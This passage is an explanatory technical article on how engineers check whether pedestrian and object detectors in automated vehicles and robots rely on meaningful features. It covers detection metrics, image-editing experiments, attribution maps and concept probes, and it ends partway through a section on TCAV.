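# Verifying that autonomous perception systems recognise objects from meaningful visual features across varying conditions

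## What it means to verify that a perception system uses the right features

Automated cars and mobile robots detect people, vehicles and obstacles with perception models, which are neural networks trained to interpret data from cameras or other sensors. Engineers supply many example images labelled with the correct answers, and training adjusts the network's weights until its outputs match the labels. Nobody specifies which properties of the image the network should use, so it may recognise pedestrians by the outline of a human body or by something that happened to accompany them in the training images, such as a stretch of pavement.

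A shortcut is a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in other conditions. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) uses the word for decision rules that score well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions. To rule out shortcuts, engineers need to find out which features a network relies on and whether it still recognises objects when the light, weather or viewpoint changes. A feature is any property of the input that affects the model's output, whether or not a person would notice it. A concept is a property that people can name, such as "wheel", "head" or "fog".

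### From camera image to brake

*Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* (Wörmann, Bogdoll and colleagues, 2022) divides the driving task into perception, situation interpretation, planning and control. Each stage uses the output of earlier ones, so if perception misses a pedestrian, the plan doesn't account for that pedestrian either.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) documents one such chain in full. SMIRK is a research system that brakes for pedestrians on country roads. It runs only in a simulator, and its developers warn against putting it in a real vehicle. A radar first picks up an object ahead, and software computes the time to collision, assuming that the car and the object both keep moving as they are. If that time is under four seconds, the software passes the latest camera image, 752 by 480 pixels, to a detector, a perception model that outputs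 the class of each object it finds and a bounding box, which is a rectangle marking the object's position. If the detector reports a pedestrian, a runtime monitor (a separate check that flags unreliable-looking outputs during operation) compares the image with the training data and applies some simple rules, such as that pedestrians do not fly. SMIRK brakes only if the combined confidence passes a threshold, and it then brakes at full power.

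*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) describes a vision network as an encoder followed by a head. The encoder turns the image into a list of numbers, called the embedding, and the head turns the embedding into an answer. In an image classifier the answer is a single class, and in a detector it is a set of boxes, each with a class and a score. SMIRK uses a one-stage detector from the YOLO family, which predicts classes and box coordinates together. Two-stage detectors first propose regions of interest and then classify them. Wörmann and colleagues describe two-stage detectors as more accurate and one-stage detectors as much faster.

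Mavridou, Gopinath and Păsăreanu (2025) point out in *Fighting AI with AI* that a wrong answer can occur because the encoder extracted the wrong concepts or because the head produced the wrong output from the right ones.

### Scoring a detector

Every box carries a confidence score between 0 and 1, and the software discards boxes whose score falls below a chosen confidence threshold. Evaluators compare the remaining boxes with the true ones by intersection over union (IoU):

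IoU = area that both boxes share ÷ area that at least one of them covers

*Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025), a comparison of pedestrian detectors, uses the usual rule that a predicted box is correct if its IoU with the true box is at least 0.5. If the true box is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, a predicted box of the same size shifted 10 pixels to the right shares 3,000 of the 5,000 square pixels the two boxes cover, so its IoU is 0.60 and it counts as correct. A shift of 15 pixels lowers the IoU to 0.45, so the box counts as a false alarm and the pedestrian as missed, although a driver looking at the screen would say the detector had found the person.

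Recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds, and the miss rate is the share it misses. Precision is the share of reported objects that are real. Lowering the confidence threshold usually raises recall and lowers precision. *Radar Guided Camera Verification for Automatic Emergency Braking* (2026) reports results for a camera check that confirms or rejects radar detections. At the deployed threshold of 0.025, recall was 0.994 and precision was 0.664 over 317 samples. A threshold of 0.080 balanced the two better, but above 0.100 recall fell too far for emergency braking.

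Average precision avoids the need to choose a single threshold. Evaluators vary the threshold across its whole range, plot precision against recall, and take the area under the curve. Mean average precision (mAP) averages this figure over all classes and, in a common version, over IoU requirements from 0.50 to 0.95. It is convenient for ranking models but much less so for judging safety. *ROD-Dataset* (2026), a benchmark for a device that warns visually impaired or distracted pedestrians of obstacles, rejects mAP as the main criterion because a roughly placed box still gives a useful warning. It also cautions against relying on overall recall, because people and cars make up 36.2% of its test objects and a model could have high overall recall while missing every fire hydrant.

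The relative importance of missed objects and false alarms depends on the machine. A false alarm from the warning device gives its user an unnecessary vibration. According to SMIRK's hazard analysis, a driver can still brake for a pedestrian the system missed, but cannot counteract the system's braking for a pedestrian who isn't there, and that braking can be fatal. A SMIRK-like system therefore cannot simply use a very low threshold to increase recall.

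### Cars and mobile robots

A mobile robot can use the same families of networks as a car, and engineers score them with the same metrics, but the robot works at much shorter distances. *MobileOcc* (2025), a dataset for robots that move among pedestrians, covers 0.4 to 10 metres ahead and 4.8 metres to either side. SMIRK's requirements extend to 80 metres, which a car at the system's top speed of 70 km/h covers in about four seconds. A robot's camera half a metre from a pedestrian may capture little more than a pair of legs, while a distant pedestrian appears whole in a car's camera image but only a few pixels tall.

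Viewpoint also limits how far test results carry over. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021), a step-by-step method for arguing that a learned component is safe, includes an example requirement that training images match the sensor position on the vehicle, so developers leave out very high or very low views of the road. By that standard, images taken from a windscreen are weak evidence about a knee-high delivery robot. An object's meaning can also differ between systems. Mavridou and colleagues work with an experimental NASA rover that must drive to a traffic cone, whereas in SMIRK's tests a cone is one of the shapes that must not trigger braking.

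### Readable, used and proper

The claim that a pedestrian detector "recognises heads" can mean three things, each of which needs different evidence: that the concept "head" can be read from the network's internals, that the network's output depends on that concept, or that people would accept the concept as a proper reason for the output.

Readability is the easiest to establish. An engineer records the network's internal activations on many images and trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from them whether a head is visible. A successful probe shows that the activations contain this information. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), it does not show that the network depends on the information, because activations can hold information left over from earlier processing that no later step uses.

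Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, showed that a probe can read a property from a network that has not learned to use it. They generated images of ten shapes in ten textures and ten colours and trained networks to classify one property while the others varied independently. Training made the irrelevant properties harder to read, but they stayed readable above chance. Colour was perfectly readable from the last convolutional layer of an untrained network, where a probe's success is not evidence that colour drives a learned decision. Probes can also respond to the wrong cues. *Probing the Probes* (2025) found that they often reach high accuracy by relying on cues that merely correlate with the concept, so a probe for "head" might respond to shoulders.

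Showing that a perception system uses a feature requires an intervention. Canizales and colleagues erase a concept from the embedding and rerun the classifier head on the result. A concept was necessary for a prediction if erasing it changes the prediction, and a small set of concepts was sufficient if the prediction stays the same when all the others are erased. Their experiments cover image classifiers, not detectors. Erasing one concept can also disturb others in practice, so a changed prediction cannot always be attributed to the erased concept alone.

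People must still judge whether a reason is proper. The standard example of an improper reason is water in pictures of ships, which often appears with a ship but does not make an object a ship. Canizales and colleagues found that the networks they studied tended to use relevant concepts, but that a significant share of explanations mixed relevant and irrelevant ones. One of the most common explanations for correctly classified ships combined "boat", "wreck" and "sea" with "sausage". The researchers used another AI model, Gemini 3 Pro, to sort the concepts into relevant and irrelevant, so the tally depends on how that model classified them.

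A detector can sometimes be right to use context. *ContextShift* (2026) notes that surroundings improve detection as well as biasing it. For example, a pedestrian is more likely where there is a pavement, so a detector that gives the pavement some weight may do better in poor light, provided it still detects people who have stepped off the pavement.

Mavridou and colleagues suggest testing whether a network calls something a truck "for the right reasons" by checking that it also detects concepts such as "metallic" and "rectangular". This check shows whether concepts appropriate for recognising a truck can be read from the network, but without an intervention it doesn't show whether either concept affected the answer.

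### Specification, fitness for use and pixels

A visual cue can be reliable under some conditions and a misleading shortcut under others, so any claim about which features a system uses must state the conditions it covers. Engineers call these conditions the operational design domain (ODD), meaning the roads, weather, light and speeds in which a system should work. SMIRK's ODD is deliberately narrow, limited to single-lane rural roads in clear daytime weather with the sun overhead, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. A detector that relied on the pedestrian's shadow might pass every test within this ODD but fail in overcast weather.

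Verification checks whether a system meets its specification, and validation checks whether it is fit for its intended use. Under AMLAS, developers first validate the learned component's requirements, by expert review or by simulating a system that obeys them, and then verify that the trained model satisfies them. One of SMIRK's requirements is that the detector miss no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres, which developers can verify with a suitable test set. Validation covers whether 7% is tolerable and whether the specification should include only upright pedestrians, since a detector could meet that specification and still miss someone lying on the road.

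Mavridou and colleagues use the requirement "Always detect pedestrians" to show why the specification itself is hard to write. An ordinary program might have to brake when a distance falls below a limit, and both the distance and the limit are quantities in the program. A SMIRK image has 360,960 pixels, and none of them represents a pedestrian. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) explains that formal logic needs symbols for things and their properties, which an array of pixels does not supply. The word "pedestrian" is also hard to define in English. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) calls an unambiguous definition an open issue and suggests that "person" may come closer to what the engineers intended.

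In practice, the labelled training images serve as an implicit specification, in which a pedestrian is whatever the annotators drew a box around. *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021) observes that this specification is not mathematically precise, whereas robustness to small changes in the input has a precise formulation. Robustness is therefore better suited to proof, but it is a much narrower property than the one safety requires.

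Engineers narrow the gap with measurable substitutes:

- AMLAS turns "identify a pedestrian" into a requirement that no box be more than 10% larger, in any dimension, than the smallest box that contains the whole person.
- SMIRK replaces "always" with a rule about time. In 99% of sequences of five consecutive images, half a second of video, the detector may miss a pedestrian within 80 metres in at most one image.
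- Czarnecki and Salay (2019), in *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving*, ask for a list of what may vary within the ODD, including pose, lighting, occlusion and clothing, along with the detection range that each driving scenario demands.
- *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022) states requirements in a logic over detected objects and successive frames. A formula of this kind can catch a pedestrian who vanishes from one frame to the next. Applied to the detector's output alone, it cannot catch one who never appeared there.

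All four make the requirement testable, and none of them constrains which cue produces the box.

### A day-and-night example

Suppose a test set contains 10,000 pedestrians, 9,500 filmed by day and 500 by night. The detector finds 97% of the daytime pedestrians and 60% of the nighttime ones.

| | Pedestrians | Found | Missed | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 9,500 | 9,215 | 285 | 97% |
| Night | 500 | 300 | 200 | 60% |
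| All | 10,000 | 9,515 | 485 | 95.15% |

The detector misses two of every five people at night, even though its overall figure looks sound. Only 5% of the pedestrians appear at night, but they account for 41% of the misses. Real data is often lopsided in this way. Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues (2024) note in *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* that common driving situations dominate the training sets of automated vehicles.

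Reporting results separately for each condition exposes the problem, and those results should include precision. In a manual check of 300 MobileOcc frames, recall fell at night while precision stayed high. In the radar-guided camera check, evening recall was 1.000, but precision dropped to 0.269, from about 0.77 by day, because street lamps and reflective surfaces caused false confirmations. *AegisBench* (2026), a test of person detection from search-and-rescue drones, applied corruptions, which are changes such as blur, noise or artificial darkness at a set strength. Every model had a recall above 0.74 on clean images and zero when the exposure dropped by 4.5 stops, to roughly one twenty-third of the original light. An operator who sees no detections in such footage cannot tell whether nobody is there or the detector has failed.

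If further training raises night recall to 97% as well, the detector finds 9,700 of the 10,000 pedestrians. Two quite different detectors could produce this result. Detector A responds to the outline of head and shoulders and misses 3% of people for various reasons. Detector B responds to upright shapes on the painted stripes of a crossing, and 97% of the pedestrians in both groups happen to be standing on a crossing. The two detectors have identical recall by day, by night and overall. But if both were tested on 1,000 more people crossing the road away from the stripes, A should find about 970 of them and B would find none.

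Hermann and Lampinen trained networks on images in which shape and colour predicted the label equally well. The networks represented colour far more clearly than shape, but test images with the same pairing could not have shown which of the two a network relied on. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) reports that in computer vision, medical imaging and language processing, one training procedure can yield many models that have equally strong test scores but behave very differently in deployment. *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025), a study of driving scenes, cites earlier work in which models trained to give identical outputs still differed markedly in their explanations, though some of that disagreement may come from the explanation methods.

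To tell A from B, engineers have to break the link between person and crossing, look inside the network, or test where the link no longer holds. Each kind of evidence answers a different question:

| Kind of evidence | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Altered images | Does the output change when engineers hide, move or replace one part of the scene? |
| Inspection of internals | Does the embedding carry a concept such as "head", and does erasing it change the output? |
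| Mathematical proofs | Does the output stay correct for every input within a precisely stated range? |
| Benchmarks by condition | What share of objects does the detector find at night, in fog or from a new viewpoint? |
| Simulation and generated scenes | How does the system respond to situations too rare or dangerous to film? |
| Track tests | Does the complete vehicle react in time under controlled conditions? |
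| Field records | Which failures occur in real use, and how often? |

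## Changing the image to find which features decide

Engineers can test whether a detector depends on the painted stripes of a crossing by erasing the stripes from a photograph of a pedestrian on the crossing and running the detector on both versions. If the edit changed nothing else, any difference in the output comes from the stripes. This controlled experiment needs no access to the network's weights, so it also works on a detector bought from a supplier.

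The hard part is changing one feature without changing anything else. Erasing the stripes also alters the brightness of the road and the contrast around the pedestrian's feet, and the editing software may leave traces. Much of the research on altered images is a dispute over what an edit actually changed.

### A paired test on 200 pedestrians

Suppose engineers cut 200 pedestrians out of street photographs and paste each one onto a different background, at the same size and position. They run the detector on all 400 images and count the pairs:

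| | Found on new background | Missed on new background | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found on original | 150 | 30 | 180 |
| Missed on original | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| Total | 156 | 44 | 200 |

Recall falls from 90% to 78%, a drop of 12 points. The 164 pedestrians with the same result on both backgrounds contribute nothing to the drop, and the McNemar test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, ignores them. It uses only the 36 whose result changed. If the background made no difference, each of these would be as likely to change in one direction as in the other, and the engineers would expect about 18 of each. The test measures how far the actual split is from that:

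(30 − 6)² ÷ (30 + 6) = 576 ÷ 36 = 16

Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 in about 5% of experiments. A split at least as uneven as 30 to 6 would come up by chance about seven times in 100,000. The size of the drop is less certain than whether there was one, with a 95% confidence interval from about 6 to 18 points.

The test assumes that the pedestrians are independent, so ten consecutive video frames of one person must not count as ten pairs. Engineers should also keep the pedestrians that the detector missed on the original background. If they tested only the 180 it had found, they would miss the six gains, and the loss would appear to be 30 in 180, or almost 17%. A clear result shows that the edit as a whole mattered, but not which part of it was responsible.

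### Shape against texture

The best-known experiment of this kind used images in which an object's shape conflicted with its texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made images such as a cat with an elephant's skin, using software that repaints one picture in the style of another. They showed 1,280 of these images to people and to convolutional neural networks (CNNs), then the standard type of vision network. The CNNs had been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Counting only answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people's answers matched the shape 95.9% of the time, compared with 22.1% for ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier.

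Training could reverse the preference for texture. When the researchers trained a ResNet-50 on photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the class, its share of shape answers rose to 81%. An object detector whose encoder was trained on both repainted and ordinary photographs reached a mean average precision of 75.1% on everyday photographs, against 70.7% with an encoder trained only on ordinary ones. The cue-conflict test covered only image classifiers.

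*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) identifies three faults in the experiment. The "texture" also included colour and pieces of outline. It covered the background as well as the object, so it took up more area than the shape. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have biased them towards shape. A more basic objection is that a network may follow the more conspicuous cue when two cues conflict but still depend on the other one in normal images.

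Burgert and colleagues therefore weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They smoothed away fine texture with a filter, removed colour, or cut the image into square tiles and shuffled them. Shuffling a 3-by-3 grid disrupts the overall outline, and shuffling a 6-by-6 grid also breaks up local shapes such as an ear or a wheel. The table gives accuracy on the altered images as a percentage of accuracy on the unaltered ones. CLIP is a network trained to match images with text.

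| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The older ResNet-50 depended far more on local shape than on texture. The two ResNet-50 rows describe the same architecture, so engineers can't tell from a network's design which features it relies on and have to test the trained network they intend to use. The method has weaknesses, some of which Burgert and colleagues state. Smoothing leaves some texture behind, and shuffling tiles creates new edges that may cause errors regardless of which features a network relies on. They also chose mostly photographs that a ResNet-50 already classified with high confidence.

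*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) criticises both the 2018 test and the work of Burgert and colleagues. The 2018 test gives the same shape preference to a network that identifies 8% of shapes and 2% of textures as to one that identifies 80% and 20%, although the second uses both cues far more. Kim and colleagues also object that Burgert and colleagues don't fully account for fine texture and still report ratios. The objection to ratios is weaker there, because all the networks in that comparison were at least 85% accurate on the unaltered images. Kim and colleagues use some images that carry only shape and others that carry only texture. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, agreement among people about the texture in an image was 0.80 for the new images and 0.29 for the 2018 ones. If people can't agree on what texture an image shows, a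 network's answer to that image is weak evidence of how it uses texture.

None of these results applies directly to cars. Burgert and colleagues found that networks for medical images depended more on colour and networks for aerial images more on texture, so the balance changes with the task. For road scenes, *On the Influence of Shape, Texture and Color for Learning Semantic Segmentation* (2024) trained separate networks on images reduced to particular cues. In scenes from the CARLA driving simulator, shape and texture were complementary, with shape more influential at the edges of objects. This shows what a network can learn from each cue, but not which cues it will use when given both.

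### Swapped backgrounds

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, sorted ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and vehicle, and separated the objects from their backgrounds. Classifiers trained on the backgrounds alone classified ordinary photographs correctly about 40 to 50% of the time, where guessing would give 11%. The researchers then pasted objects onto backgrounds from other photographs, either of the same class or of a class chosen at random. Accuracy was lower on the random backgrounds than on the same-class ones, by 6 to 14 percentage points for classifiers trained on all of ImageNet and by 13 to 22 points for those trained only on the nine classes.

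The same-class set controls for the effects of the editing. One ResNet-50 scored 96.2% on the unedited photographs, 82.3% on same-class backgrounds and 76.3% on random ones. Unfamiliar backgrounds therefore don't explain the whole 20-point drop from the first figure to the last, because the network lost 14 of those points even with a background of the right kind.

The 200 pedestrians need the same control, so engineers would paste them onto other pavements as well as the new kind of background. If recall on the other pavements were 85%, then 5 of the 12 lost points would come from cutting and pasting, or from something else common to both sets, and 7 from the kind of background. A second McNemar test, between the two pasted sets, would show whether that 7-point difference is larger than chance would explain.

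*ContextShift* applied the design to five current detectors, using everyday photographs. In 1,079 images that each contained one object, a new natural background increased the number of missed objects by 90 to 227%, depending on the detector, while false alarms fell by 33 to 61%. Mostly the detectors failed to put any box on the object, rather than mistaking it for something else. In the scenes least typical for an object, the share of objects that received a well-placed box at any confidence fell by 22.5%, but the average confidence of the remaining boxes fell by only 3.3%. Lowering the confidence threshold therefore recovers only part of the loss.

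To check that pasting was not the cause, the same researchers ranked 36,335 objects in unedited photographs by how typical their surroundings were. The detectors missed 29 to 66% more objects in the least typical fifth than in the middle fifth. This comparison isn't a controlled experiment, since objects in unusual places may also be smaller or partly hidden.

Even a typical background can make a detector miss an object. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) placed 44 seals that a detector had found into 15 environments each. The detector missed 42 of the 660 resulting seals, or 6.4%. It missed almost none in offices and cities, but it missed 31.8% on beaches, the worst environment, even though beaches are a natural setting for seals. Sand, rocks and snow sometimes obscured the animals' features. Changing the background also changes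 how well an object stands out, so a test of context should keep the contrast between the pedestrian and the background constant.

### Traces of the edit

Pasted or generated objects can also be too easy to find. In *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?*, Mütze, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) put unusual objects into street photographs using inpainting, in which software fills a chosen region with generated content. Because the detectors might have been responding to the edit itself, they tested Grounding DINO, a detector that looks for whatever a text prompt describes, on edits that contained no proper object, using the prompt "object on the street".

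| What replaced the object | Images | Images with a detection there |
|---|---|---|
| Plain white oval | 179 | 175 |
| Plain grey oval | 179 | 162 |
| Patch of road copied from the same scene | 16 | 1 |
| Generated road surface, with the object painted out | 21 | 0 |

A bright shape with a sharp boundary almost always set off the detector. The copied patches also had sharp boundaries but contrasted little with their surroundings, and they almost never set it off. None of the painted-out regions did. The samples of copied patches and painted-out regions are small, but they suggest that inpainting alone does not set off this detector. Anyone using the method on a different detector would need to repeat the check.

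Covering the background with a plain colour has its own effect on the network. *Object-Only Is Not Context-Free* (2026) studied image search, in which an encoder finds pictures similar to a given one. When removing the background made a search fail, the object's embedding had moved towards those of other things photographed against plain backgrounds. A network that performs badly on a cut-out pedestrian may therefore be reacting to the blank surroundings rather than to the loss of the street. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) uses black, white and patterned noise to guard against dependence on one fill.

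Two further checks help to separate the effect of the edit from the effect of the editing tool. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026), a study of image descriptions, recreated all its edited images with a different type of inpainting program, and the main result held. *Reference-Guided Diffusion Inpainting For Multimodal Counterfactual Generation* (2025) put objects back into road scenes by inpainting and ran a standard detector on them. The scores fell modestly. Because the objects were still in place, this drop gives a rough measure of how much the editing itself lowers scores.

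### Removed objects and missing parts

Engineers can also remove something near the object of interest and leave the object itself unchanged. In *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk*, Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2018) erased one object at a time from photographs and checked how well networks recognised the rest. One of their tests used a segmentation network, which assigns a class to every pixel. In one street scene, erasing a car led the network to mark a sidewalk where there was none. The network was also less accurate on unedited photographs without cars. Its IoU for the road was 0.86 in 258 images with a car and 0.68 in 149 without one. For sidewalks, it was 0.67 with a car and 0.40 without.

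Their test for classifiers checks whether the object itself affects the score more than the objects around it. For a picture of a desk with a keyboard and a monitor, a keyboard classifier should give a higher score when the monitor is erased than when the keyboard is erased. An ordinary classifier failed a strict version of this test in 34% of cases, giving the picture without the object a higher score than at least one picture that still contained it. Training on edited pictures, with a penalty for such reversals, reduced the failures to 25%.

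*What Do They See?* (2026) applies object removal to the driving dataset nuScenes. For each scene, it provides the original image and one copy for every detected object, with that object painted out. Earlier driving studies blacked objects out, but a black patch on a road is itself unfamiliar input for a network. The dataset is for models that map images directly to driving actions, so it shows which objects affect the driving but not which features make an object recognisable.

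*Hallucination in Object Detection* (Kayhan, Vredebregt and van Gemert, 2021), the most informative study of object parts, did not need to edit images because many of the bicycles it used had already lost a part. The researchers collected DelftBikes, a set of 10,000 bicycle photographs. People labelled 22 parts on each bicycle as intact, damaged, absent or occluded, and drew a box where an absent part would have been. The researchers trained three detectors on the parts that were present in 8,000 photographs and tested them on the other 2,000.

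The detectors often reported parts that were not there, sometimes in the place where the missing part would have been. RetinaNet and YOLOv3 each reported about 20% of the missing parts with an IoU of at least 0.5, and Faster R-CNN reported 14%. When position was ignored, RetinaNet and YOLOv3 reported almost 80% and Faster R-CNN reported 32%. RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN had similar average precision, so that score alone would not have revealed the difference between them. A detector that reports a front wheel on a bicycle without one must be relying on the frame, the other parts or the usual layout of the photograph.

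However, the figures probably overstate the problem. The "missing" category includes occluded parts as well as absent ones, and some of the occluded parts were still partly visible. Occluded parts make up about two-fifths of the category across the dataset. Kayhan and colleagues acknowledge that the position of an absent part is partly guesswork. Missing parts are also easier to fill in on bicycles photographed from the side in similar poses than on pedestrians in traffic.

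An object's position can affect detection even when the whole object is visible. Mütze and colleagues generated 2,000 versions of each of several street scenes, placing a random object at a random spot on the road in each version. The Grounding DINO detector's misses clustered in particular areas of the image, even when the object was always a robot. These areas differed between scenes, prompts and detectors. Testing hundreds of different objects at one spot would not reveal this weakness.

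### When context is a sensible cue

Using context can help a classifier. Xiao and colleagues estimated that classifiers trained on their nine classes needed the background to classify about 35% of the test images correctly. Training on images with randomly swapped backgrounds raised accuracy on such images by 17.3 percentage points but lowered it on ordinary photographs, where backgrounds are useful.

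When a parked car hides all but a pedestrian's head and shoulders, a detector that draws a box around the whole person has to infer the legs from what people usually look like. The same kind of inference leads a detector to report a wheel on a bicycle that is missing one. It helps with the pedestrian because the hidden part almost always exists.

Shetty and colleagues want models that use context when it is available and still recognise objects without it. For a pedestrian detector, this means testing that it still detects a plainly visible person when the crossing is erased from the image, and that it does not report a person on an empty crossing. If the detector passes both tests, it can reasonably take some help from the surroundings in poor light.

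Training on edited images can remove some of the dependence. *ContextShift* added about 11,000 edited images to the training data of a YOLO detector, which then missed 9 to 21% fewer objects in unedited photographs, depending on the type of edit.

### Attribution maps

To test one edit at a time, engineers must first suspect a cue. An attribution map is meant to find the cue for them by marking which parts of an image influenced the output. The occlusion method slides a grey patch across the image and colours each position on the map by how far the detector's score falls. Gradient methods calculate how much the score would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker. They are much faster than occlusion because one backward pass through the network covers every pixel.

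Occlusion and gradient maps can both give a false picture of a network that works well. Suppose a detector reports a person if it sees either a head or a pair of legs. When both are visible, hiding one doesn't change the result, because the other is enough. An occlusion map made with a small patch would therefore mark neither, although the detector relies on nothing else. If the score is already at its maximum, slight changes to the head won't affect it either, so a gradient map may leave the head blank even though it produced the score. Occlusion also shares the problem with plain fills, since a grey square is itself a kind of object.

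In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Julius Adebayo and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced a trained classifier's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and drew the maps again. A map that explains what the network learned should change greatly. Maps from plain gradients and from Grad-CAM, a popular method that works on a late layer, did change. Maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM hardly changed and still traced the outlines of objects, much as an edge-detection filter would. A crisp outline of a pedestrian from either of these two methods therefore doesn't show that the network uses the human form, since they could produce such outlines even after the learned weights had been randomised.

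That test is only a minimum requirement. In *Post hoc Explanations May be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo and colleagues trained image classifiers to rely on shortcuts planted in the data, then examined whether explanations would reveal them to someone who didn't know what to look for. The methods they tested, including attribution maps and concept-based ones, were ineffective, especially for shortcuts with no obvious location, such as a blurred background. The attribution maps also sometimes pointed to a shortcut in a network that did not use it.

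In road scenes, fog, dusk and lens blur affect the whole image. A map that highlights a pedestrian's torso can't show whether the network used the torso's outline, its texture or the amount of blur on it. Comparing maps between real and simulated scenes has the same problem. Maps can still suggest features for engineers to test by erasing them, such as the stripes beneath a pedestrian.

### Predictive patterns that people cannot see

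All these methods assume that a person can name the cue, or at least see it once a map highlights it. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, gave evidence that some useful cues are invisible to people. They worked with adversarial examples, which are images with tiny, calculated changes that cause a network to give a wrong answer. For instance, they altered a picture of a dog until a trained classifier answered "cat", then labelled it "cat", although a person would still plainly see a dog. They then trained a new classifier from scratch only on these apparently mislabelled images, and it classified unaltered test photographs far better than chance.

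The new classifier could not have learned what cats look like from the visible content, which never matched the label. The tiny changes must have carried patterns that also occur in real photographs of cats. On this view, a network that relies on these patterns is doing what it was trained to do, because they help it predict the label.

The online journal *Distill* published a set of replies in the same year. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that fooled a classifier, but a new classifier trained on them learned nothing useful about real images, so at least some adversarial examples are plain errors. Gabriel Goh found signs that visible features had leaked into one of the two relabelled datasets and could explain part of the result. That objection applies much less to the second dataset, because its wrong labels followed a fixed rule that made any leaked visible features misleading.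 The replies narrow the claim but do not overturn the central finding that classifiers can learn real regularities that people do not see.

These experiments used image classifiers, and it is an open question how far road-scene detectors depend on such patterns. If they do, a detector could pass every test that swaps backgrounds or erases stripes and still depend partly on fine patterns left by one camera's sensor or compression software. Engineers can test for this, even if they can't see the pattern, by filming the same pedestrians with a second camera and comparing the detector's results on each pair of images.

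## Testing the network's internals for body parts and other human concepts

Engineers who have a detector's weights can look for concepts such as "head" or "leg" in its activations, the numbers the network computes between the input image and the output boxes. Editing a photograph shows whether the output depends on the edited part. Examining the activations can also show what information was present when the detector made an error, for example whether the activations encoded a head even though the detector reported no person.

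Each layer of a network computes one number per neuron, called its activation, from the activations of the layer before. The methods in this section look for a concept in the combined activations of several neurons, usually with a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the activations whether the concept is present.

### Building a concept probe

Engineers build and test a probe for "head" in four steps:

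1. They collect images that show a head and images that don't. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, ran some of their experiments with only 30 images from a search engine. Vision-language models can replace the example images with a text description.
2. They run every image through the network and record the activations at one layer.
3. They fit a linear classifier to the recorded activations. It multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results.
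4. They test the classifier on images that it has not seen.

For activations a₁ to aₙ, weights w₁ to wₙ and a constant b, the probe computes a score s and converts it to a value p between 0 and 1:

s = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˢ)

Suppose a layer has only two neurons, and training sets the probe's weights to 1.6 and 1.2 and its constant to −3. An image with activations 3 and 1 scores 4.8 + 1.2 − 3 = 3, so p is about 0.95 and the probe classifies the image as containing a head. An image with activations 1 and 0.5 scores 1.6 + 0.6 − 3 = −0.8, so p is about 0.31 and the probe classifies it as having no head.

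The weights also define the direction in which moving the activations raises the probe's score fastest. In this example, the direction is (0.8, 0.6) when scaled to length 1. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues call it a concept activation vector.

Any set of images yields such a direction, even if the images have nothing in common. Real layers have thousands of activations, so a linear classifier can often separate a few dozen arbitrary images from a few dozen others. Engineers therefore also train probes on randomly chosen images and check that the "head" probe clearly outperforms them on new images.

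A probe that beats the random ones may still have learned the wrong concept. Sorting unrelated images by how well they match the probe's direction helps reveal this error. When Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by a direction for "CEO", the top three showed pinstripes, which suggests that the direction partly represented business clothing. The researchers also suggest training a probe to tell two related concepts apart. A probe trained to distinguish heads from shoulders can't succeed merely by detecting the upper body.

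### Moving along the concept direction

A good probe shows that the activations contain information about heads. To find out whether the output responds to that information, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues developed Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV). It measures how the network's score for a class changes when the activations move slightly in the concept direction v. If h is the part of the network that turns the layer's activations a into the class score, the sensitivity S is:

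S = lim(ε→0) [h(a + εv) − h(a)] ÷ ε = ∇h(a) · v

The gradient ∇h(a) gives the rate at which the class score changes with each activation. If the gradient for one pedestrian image is (2, −1) and the head direction is (0.8, 0.6), S is 1.6 − 0.6 = 1.0, so moving the activations slightly in the head direction raises the person score. For another image with a gradient of (0.5, −1), S is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so the same move lowers the score.

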